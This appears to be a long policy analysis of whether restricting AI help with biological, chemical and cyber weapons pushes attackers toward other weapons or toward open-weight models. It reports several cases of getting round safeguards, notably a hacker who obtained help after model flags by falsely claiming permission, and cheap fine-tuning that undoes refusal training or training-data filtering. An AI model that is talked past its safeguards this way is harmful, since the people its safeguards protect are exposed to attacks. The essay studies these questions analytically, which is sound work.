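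However, the models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. Later models do much better on written tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It is unclear how much this improvement would help a novice in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

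A restriction can still influence people the model would not have helped, if they believe it would have. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. A novice who is refused may likewise overestimate how much the model would have helped and spend months looking for a jailbreak.

A refusal could also increase harm by ending a hopeless project early. Someone who would have wasted a year on a biological weapon with a model's encouragement might build a bomb instead. But Aum Shinrikyo worked on several weapons at once, so time spent on one weapon doesn't necessarily keep a group from using another.

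### From biology to chemistry

A shift from biological to chemical weapons is plausible because the same person might want either. Both can kill without a conventional weapon and frighten far more people than they injure. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a brief for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, treats the two together and lists what an attacker would need for either, including scientific knowledge, materials, laboratory access and a means of delivery. A group that already has a building and a willing supplier could keep using them after it changes weapons, though its scientists may not be able to switch.

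The major developers' frameworks cover both biological and chemical weapons, which makes switching from one to the other less attractive. Someone who gives up on a biological weapon and asks the same model about a nerve agent should meet similar filters.

Restricting AI help equally across weapons domains doesn't completely remove the reason to switch between them. It takes away AI's contribution to each weapon but leaves the ordinary difficulty of making it. If AI would have helped an amateur more in making a working pathogen than a working poison, restricting both would still favour poison.

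Developers may also give the two domains unequal attention within a shared category. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the automated weapons tests all cover biology, while Anthropic relied on people probing the model to assess chemistry. The extra safeguards it applied as a precaution restrict research biology. Neither fact shows that the chemistry filters are weak. But two of the three chemists gave the unrestricted model a rating above the biologists' median, so a weak chemistry filter could matter a good deal. Three chemists are too few to settle which domain the model helps more.

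When Fable's filter flags a question, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the user may get a safe or less capable reply instead of a blank refusal. This may make users less likely to switch from biology to another weapons domain, because they may think they are still making progress. Nobody has published a test of this.

### From biology to hacking

A shift from biology to cyberattacks is much less likely, because most intrusions would be useless to someone who wants to kill large numbers of people. Most people who use AI to break into computers want money or secrets, which a pathogen can't provide.

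Biological and cyber attacks also involve different work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find a software flaw, write the attack and carry it out entirely within digital systems. A biological attacker has to acquire materials and get experiments to work. A biologist's skills are little use for attacking a computer network, although a capable AI agent could supply some of the missing expertise. AI might therefore make switching from biological to cyber attacks easier in future than it was for earlier terrorist groups, provided the attacker could get cyber help from some model.

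The people most likely to switch would be those who want to disrupt a society and don't much care how. For them, a cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could replace a biological attack. A state might also weigh the two against each other, but it would normally assign them to separate teams, so its biologists would not switch to cyberattacks because an AI refused to help them.

A rise in AI-assisted hacking is not evidence that restricting AI help with biological weapons moves effort to hacking. Groups such as Vapor Panda were breaking into networks before they used AI, and they had good reason to adopt it whether or not any company restricted help with biology. To attribute any of the rise to those restrictions, investigators would have to find hackers who had first tried to make a biological weapon.

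Some cyberattacks may form part of a biological or chemical plot. Chaudhry and Klein warn that attackers could target research laboratories or water treatment plants to cause a harmful release. Someone who classified these attacks by the first crime committed would record them as moves to hacking, although the attacker's aim had not changed.

### What attackers have asked AI for

The best-known violent attackers who used AI were interested in conventional explosives. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT's responses contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity.

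On 17 May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators later charged another man with supplying chemicals to the bomber. An FBI affidavit in that case describes records from an AI chat program that show the bomber had researched explosives.

These cases show that violent people consult AI about bombs, but they are not evidence that restricting AI help with one kind of weapon moves people to another. Nothing in the public record suggests that either man first wanted a biological or chemical weapon, or that a model's refusal led him to explosives. The police account also doesn't establish how much the answers helped. The Las Vegas attacker had years of military training and, if OpenAI is right, learned nothing from ChatGPT that he couldn't have found with an ordinary search.

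Anthropic's September 2026 report on eight months of disrupted activity covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) notes that several incidents involved people using the company's models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". In one case someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to the Florida radio station WDBO.

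These incidents show that biological requests reach hosted models. They are weaker evidence of how many people want biological weapons, because the same research can serve a vaccine project, and the phrase "could support" doesn't establish what the user intended. The mix of cases also doesn't measure what attackers want overall, because a company finds most of its cases where its detection is best, and biology has some of the broadest filters.

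### Why no known case is weak evidence

No publicly documented case shows an attacker moving from one weapons domain to another because an AI model refused to help. This is some reason to doubt that such shifts are common, but it doesn't show that they never happen.

Few people attempt biological attacks, and the Global Terrorism Database records fewer than one a year. Suppose that since 2025 AI models had refused to help five people who were seriously trying to build a biological weapon, and investigators knew what all five did next. Even if none had switched to another kind of weapon, the true rate of switching could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 30 such people and no switches, the upper limit would fall to about 10%.

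Investigators have limited information about whether people who are refused AI help with one weapon switch to another. If a quarter of the people refused switched weapons, and one in five of those switches became public, there would be a 77% chance of seeing no public case among five people refused. AI companies hold the records of refusals, while police and intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about plots, and neither group usually publishes complete records. Prosecutors may also have no reason to mention a suspect's abandoned interest in biology if they can convict the person for building a bomb.

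A long delay between the refusal and the attack can also hide the connection between them. Anthropic's default retention period is 30 days, so if a person took six months to choose another weapon, the record of the original refusal might be gone unless the company had flagged the account and kept its history longer.

### Data that would reveal a shift

The total number of users who trigger each filter would almost certainly not reveal a shift from one weapons domain to another. Suppose a new biological filter stops 50 people who mean harm, and ten of them turn to chemical weapons. If 2,000 users a month already trigger the chemistry filter, the ten add only 0.5%, well within normal variation. The shift would be obvious to anyone who could follow the original 50, since a fifth of them would appear in the chemistry filter's records.

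A provider can't identify those 50 in advance, because most people who trigger a biology filter are harmless. But many filters score each request and block those above a cut-off. The provider could compare users whose requests scored just above the cut-off with users who asked nearly the same thing, scored just below it and got an answer. If questions about poisons or explosives later rose more among the blocked users, the block would be a likely cause. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that these users were already interested in several weapons.

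Another way to look for displacement is to compare users' activity before and after a safeguard changes. If a company tightens its biology filter and leaves the others alone, any shift should appear soon afterwards among the users the new filter affects. The effects of relaxing the cyber filter, as happened with Fable 5.1, would be harder to interpret because doing so also leads to more legitimate security work. Anthropic could look for changes among its contractors after April 2026, when their eleven months without biological filters ended. But the company found no misuse in that group, so it may contain nobody whom the filters would have diverted.

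One provider's records would still miss anyone who took their new plan to another company or a private model. Companies would have to share information about the few users they judge dangerous, with legal limits to protect the many researchers who trigger filters by accident. Police could help by recording every AI request found on a suspect's devices, including refused ones, and their dates. They would need to do this for abandoned and failed plots as well as completed attacks.

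## The argument that adaptation makes restriction pointless

Some security writers and policy researchers think attackers adapt so easily that restricting AI models achieves little. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren took this as an admission that governments can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious actors, and called the attempt "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to concentrate on securing networks, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

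Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take a milder view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which models people build and how those models spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They recommend preparing society for the capabilities as a complement to the controls.

In full, the argument has four premises:

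1. An adequate substitute for the restricted model exists, or soon will.
2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. It will do about as much harm.
4. Restriction burdens defenders more than attackers.

Attackers' adaptation alone makes restriction pointless only if almost all of them switch to substitutes that work almost as well. Suppose 80% of attackers switch to a substitute that is 90% as effective, and the rest give up. Harm then falls to 72% of its original level, even though most attackers evade the restriction. But if the restriction also weakened defenders so much that each attack did 40% more damage, total harm would be about 101% of the original level.

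### An adequate substitute exists or soon will

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risk instead of reducing it. His main example is R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled the leading closed models, even though US export controls limited the chips the company could buy. Gomes concludes that no single country is likely to contain the spread of such models.

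Falling costs support his argument. He cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $53 in a year and less than $3 in two. These figures cover only the use of finished models. Training a new frontier model remains extremely expensive, so attackers still depend on someone else to build and release a substitute.

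Gomes also offers evidence that people find ways around restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Neither example involves attackers looking for a dangerous capability. An employee who turns to a forbidden chatbot for help with a report has dozens of adequate chatbots to choose from. The smuggling figure doesn't show how many chips the controls kept out.

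Gomes expects that more users would stay where someone can audit them if governments offered supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. But he concedes that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave, and restrictions on misuse are meant to stop those people. His preferred solution is to build checks into AI chips. In response to the objection that some people would evade the checks, he compares them to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary. By that standard, a restriction on a model is also worth having if it makes evasion considerably harder.

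In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that substitutes will arrive but draws a different conclusion. She distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. Building the most advanced model at any time takes enormous resources, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to do it. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after the first model achieves it. She estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

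To show where this leads, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, real nuclear controls took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck to control.

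Toner therefore rejects any attempt to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading, but she thinks a delay can be very useful. She calls the period between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, they could help infrastructure operators strengthen their systems, build the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery after a major attack. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease detection. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations.

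Developers can lengthen a buffer by slowing the spread of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner. If testers predict a capability six months before any model has it, and open-weight models match the first such model six months after its release, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner favours the current practice in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents appear months or years later.

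The value of a delay depends on when defenders start work. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and models not covered by the restriction catch up in six months. If defenders start as soon as the restricted model appears, attackers have the capability for two and a half years before the defence is ready, instead of three. If defenders wait until the other models catch up, the dangerous period still lasts three years but starts six months later. If the defence takes only two months, such as finding and fixing a particular set of software flaws, defenders who start promptly would finish before attackers have the capability.

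In cybersecurity the measured lag is around half a year, so the buffer can be long enough to fix many flaws but is probably too short to replace the old equipment in a power grid. Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. These are reasons to start early, but not to give up the restriction, because without it defenders would have even less time.

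### Attackers will find it and use it

In June 2026, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the model had freed attackers from choosing between a highly capable AI agent and keeping their activity out of a provider's logs. Until then, in his account, attackers who wanted a highly capable agent had to use a hosted one. Even if they kept their fake accounts open and got the agent to cooperate, the provider logged everything, and investigators who later found the account could read their methods, goals and targets.

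Saxe pointed out that a group could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight data-centre processors, and expected smaller versions to need less. He thought training the model to accept any request "should be trivial". He also predicted that underground businesses would rent out access to such models, just as others already sell malware and stolen passwords.

Saxe concedes that restrictions had been working. He writes that the risk of exposure "seems to have been costly enough" to help limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. If he is right, monitoring by hosted providers prevented attacks for most of a year, which is the kind of delay that Toner values. But he supports this claim about the past no better than his prediction. He gives no count of attackers who held back before GLM-5.2 or switched to it afterwards.

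Logging didn't deter everyone. Uren describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, a security research group, obtained the working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker eventually got help by claiming to have permission for the work. The hacker had also edited a CV on the same compromised server, which gave investigators a full name and location. Someone that careless was unlikely to worry about a provider's logs. Saxe's dilemma is more plausible for spies and experienced criminals, who have more to lose and think harder about getting caught, but they are also the most likely to run a private model undetected.

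Uren thinks the same hacker could now get equally good results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. But attackers have little reason to switch while a hosted model keeps helping, as Cisco Talos' logs showed. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that DeepSeek's V4 models hadn't become as popular with attackers as Claude Code, and suggested that large models were hard to deploy and that outside hosts might be monitoring their customers. By October, Vapor Panda and other groups were using DeepSeek on a large scale, so attackers do find substitutes, though not always quickly.

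Police operations against malware services give some idea of how much effort a forced move takes. Uren recounts that Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, disrupted several such services. Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, disappeared in May 2024 and returned by October. SystemBC took up to three months to return, and DanaBot took up to six. Some customers of the disrupted services moved to Rhadamanthys, an information-stealing program, until police took that down too in November 2025.

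The security company Proofpoint found that criminals then had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around other tools. The operations also spread distrust, and some sellers became stricter about whom they would deal with. Uren compares this police work to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. His reasoning seems to apply equally to hosted AI models, where a provider can keep closing accounts. It applies poorly to open-weight models, because neither account bans nor police seizures can reach all the copies people have already downloaded.

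### The substitute will do about as much harm

This premise is strongest for routine hacking. The hacker in the OALABS case gave vague instructions and relied for most of the expertise on two models, neither of which is still at the frontier. If an open-weight model can already do a job, restricting a stronger one prevents little of that kind of harm. The premise is weaker for the hardest attacks, since open-weight models have scored far below the leading closed ones at building exploits.

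In biology, the best available evidence on how much safeguards reduce harm is a survey of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Among the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

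The institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants first gave a baseline, then revised it for various assumptions about AI and safeguards:

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
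| The same influenza assumption, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% forecast assumed that frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies legally required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The forecast was 0.85 percentage points lower than under the same influenza assumption without these safeguards, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase from the baseline. Since the question concerned epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, that difference represents at least 850 expected deaths a year.

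The experts evidently didn't think restriction was pointless under those conditions. But the forecast assumed that no frontier model had open weights, so it doesn't cover attackers who can download a comparable substitute. It also combines AI safeguards with checks on DNA orders. Those checks would hinder an attacker whichever model they used, so only part of the predicted reduction can be attributed to the AI restrictions.

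The median respondent in the survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. In OpenAI's later tests with SecureBio, the open-weight gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in biology after harmful training, so some of the ability that worried the experts may already be available in open models.

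The annual risk has not necessarily risen to 1.5%. The respondents may have assumed that a model with such a high test score would also greatly help people in a laboratory. AI passed the written test years earlier than expected, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced no evidence that mid-2025 models could enable half of non-experts to make a virus. If only later models provide practical help, restricting them could still prevent much of the harm.

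### Restriction burdens defenders more than attackers

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team used AI agents to study more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the attack logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company complained that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

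Hugging Face didn't name the models, according to Fortune (2026), but the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used the model to help reconstruct the attack and work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The incident gave critics of AI restrictions an unusually clear example. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need more powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones, CNA reported. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, instead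 wanted AI companies to "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety" by giving different users different capabilities. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

At first, nobody outside OpenAI knew who the attacker was. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Hugging Face's observation that the attacker, whatever model it used, "was bound by no usage policy". On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. The defenders had faced a restriction that the attacker hadn't, but no criminal had jailbroken a hosted model or switched to an open one. The case is therefore evidence that restrictions can burden defenders, but it doesn't show how easily attackers avoid them.

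Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because its business is hosting open-weight models and it had suitable hardware and staff who knew how to use it. A hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack would probably have neither the hardware nor the staff. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an incident, partly so that stolen passwords and other sensitive data don't leave their systems. Protecting that data would be a reason to prepare a local model even if hosted models never refused.

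Filters are likely to hinder defenders more than attackers in some cases, because a defender must work quickly and follow an employer's rules, while an attacker can lie, open another account or wait. Saxe argues that defenders had used frontier models to find and fix software flaws much faster than attackers exploited new ones, and that taking Mythos away from them was therefore a mistake. He would give the best models to defenders and security companies even if some attackers got access too.

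However, it is much easier to see when restrictions hinder defenders than when they hinder attackers. A security team can complain publicly when a model refuses its request, as Hugging Face did, but attackers who give up leave almost no trace, so a tally of public cases would make restrictions look worse than they are. Whether a restriction does more good than harm also depends on what it blocks. Refusing to read attack logs hinders defenders a great deal and attackers very little, whereas refusing to build a working exploit for an unpatched flaw may do the reverse.

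### Safeguards that depend on what rivals release

Developers have written a version of the argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

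These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a company that keeps its own filters loses customers and annoys legitimate researchers without preventing much harm. Both policies also set conditions for using the clauses. OpenAI committed to confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment, checking that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

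A rival could easily trigger such a clause. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found large differences between developers' safety practices. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had published only a framework for moderating inputs. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The researchers warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

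If every developer has such a clause, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. A novice has a 3% chance of success with the best model from anyone else, and a 15% chance with A's or B's model if its safeguards are off:

| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 3% | 15% |
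| A drops its safeguards | 15% | 15% |

Once company A drops its safeguards, company B's prevent nothing, because the novice can use A's model. B can then truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards adds no risk. After B drops them, A can point to B's model and make the same claim. Neither company can lower the risk by restoring its safeguards alone, but together they could cut the novice's chance of success from 15% to 3%. Restriction can therefore reduce risk even when neither company's safeguards would do so alone.

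A mistake could also start the process. If A wrongly believes that B's model is equally dangerous and unprotected, A might relax its safeguards first, and B would then have a real reason to follow. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts reduces this danger. Its promise to check the effect on overall risk helps less, because B would correctly find that relaxing its own safeguards doesn't increase that risk. If a company announces a change publicly, outsiders can object, but every competitor also learns that its own clause may now apply.

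Developers could instead measure every model against a fixed baseline, as Anthropic does when it compares a model's help with what was available in 2023, so that rivals' releases can't make a dangerous model look safe. But a company may then keep restricting help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, which hurts legitimate users. A law that bound all the relevant developers would deal with the problem more directly, but any developer outside its reach could still supply attackers with a substitute.

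### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over substitutes became political in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted American technology companies to defend open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* adds that the Trump administration had reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models four days before the companies' open letter of 24 July.

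The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

Much of Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concerns economics. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They acknowledge that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers can find and fix more weaknesses than one company can. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

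The signatories therefore don't claim that restriction is pointless. Their security argument depends mainly on the premise that restriction burdens defenders more than attackers. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is also an argument that a restriction would be futile, but it is based on whom the ban would cover rather than how attackers would adapt.

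Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The first two would delay substitutes and also slow Anthropic's competitors. Critics had accused the company of trying to protect its business, which Amodei denied. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models.

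Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let attackers use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's examples of defensive benefits come from cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and then fix it.

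Neither side has shown which effect is larger across all uses of AI, and Amodei wants testing before release to help settle such questions. The signatories also support rigorous evaluation, but they would base protections on harm that has already occurred. This standard may work for ordinary software flaws, which companies can fix after the first attacks. For a model that helps someone cause an epidemic, the first demonstrated harm could be the epidemic itself, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

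Testing before release can prevent this only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Amodei recognises that the system would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing them.

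## Restrictions designed to withstand adaptation

Most AI restrictions apply to only one company or model, so an attacker can switch to another. A restriction is harder to get around if the alternatives also get worse. Governments and developers can extend the restriction to more developers, weaken open-weight models before release, control the materials an attack needs, help defenders fix their systems first, or warn other providers about banned users.

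### Covering more developers and countries

An attacker who loses access to one developer's model gains little by switching to another's if both have similar restrictions. In the formula for remaining harm, extending similar restrictions to more developers mainly lowers *e*, the effectiveness attackers keep after switching models. It may also lower *s*, the share who switch, because fewer substitutes are worth switching to. This is consistent with evidence from attack-for-hire websites, where wider action had longer-lasting effects than closing a single site.

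China has been the largest gap in coverage, because its developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 technologies outright and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that the banned technologies would include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson gives the example of technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself, and warns that non-state groups could acquire it.

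Exporters would need a licence to transfer the weights or core technology of any general-purpose model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model reaches the compute threshold and only four reach the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek's models, which attackers seem to prefer, reach neither. They might still qualify as top-ten models, but the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

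The licensing rules may not stop many open-weight releases. They exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Developers could also build new models just under the 2-trillion limit.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, and the rules were not final by mid-November. However, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

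Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already weakened the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models and strengthened the defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The report gives no test results, so it is unclear how much ability these models lost. The draft may not have been the only cause, because Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries announced their plans.

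Even a strict export ban would not cover some of the most important attackers. Vapor Panda and the groups TeamT5 observed have links to China, and an export ban doesn't limit what people in China can use. It also can't recall the copies of DeepSeek's models that people elsewhere have downloaded. Bloomberg names developers that have reduced their models' cyber abilities, and DeepSeek isn't among them. If one capable developer stays outside a restriction, attackers can use its model, and *e* falls only to the level that model allows.

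### Weakening open-weight models before release

A developer can try to ensure that an open-weight model is a poor substitute even after someone modifies it. This also lowers *e*. A few hundred steps of further training can undo refusal training, so researchers have studied filtering the training data instead.

In the 2025 "Deep Ignorance" experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous subjects from the data before training language models, which made the models worse at answering questions on those subjects. Recovering the lost performance in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of text. The filtering was therefore much harder to undo than refusal training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates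 that an attacker could now reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need a suitable set of texts and the skill to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on data that included viral proteins and others on data with those proteins filtered out, then tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest and largest models, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Both kinds of model improved almost equally on other proteins, so the filter did little damage to ordinary research uses.

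The protection was uneven and easy to remove. Most of the performance loss was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses. For mutation effects, the researchers could be confident of a loss only in that family. Further training on the filtered-out proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might better protect models larger than those tested.

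Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make data filtering harder to undo, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first filtered medical text out of the training data. During the rest of the training, they also repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

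A twentyfold increase is less impressive when the starting cost is so low. It would raise the cost of an $80 attack to $1,600, which a ransomware gang could easily pay. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so this gives only a sense of scale. Only the first person to alter and share a model has to pay this cost.

Filtering training data may work less well against cyber misuse. A developer can leave out examples of attacks, but finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding code, which customers want the model to do. Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive cyber material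 from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove it before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer could then produce two versions from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a weaker one for everyone else.

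### Controlling physical steps

Someone who gets instructions for a biological or chemical weapon from an AI model still has to obtain the materials. Controls on those materials lower the chance of success whether the attacker got help from a jailbroken model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so switching models doesn't get around them.

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Sellers of chemical precursors to explosives or poisons can refuse or report suspicious purchases.

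The rules on DNA orders were patchy in 2025. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. No federal law required suppliers to screen every order. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

Chemical rules were older and stronger. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept inspections. Since 2021, EU law has barred the general public from buying several explosives precursors above set concentrations without a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. In July 2023, however, the US Congress let the country's security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapse.

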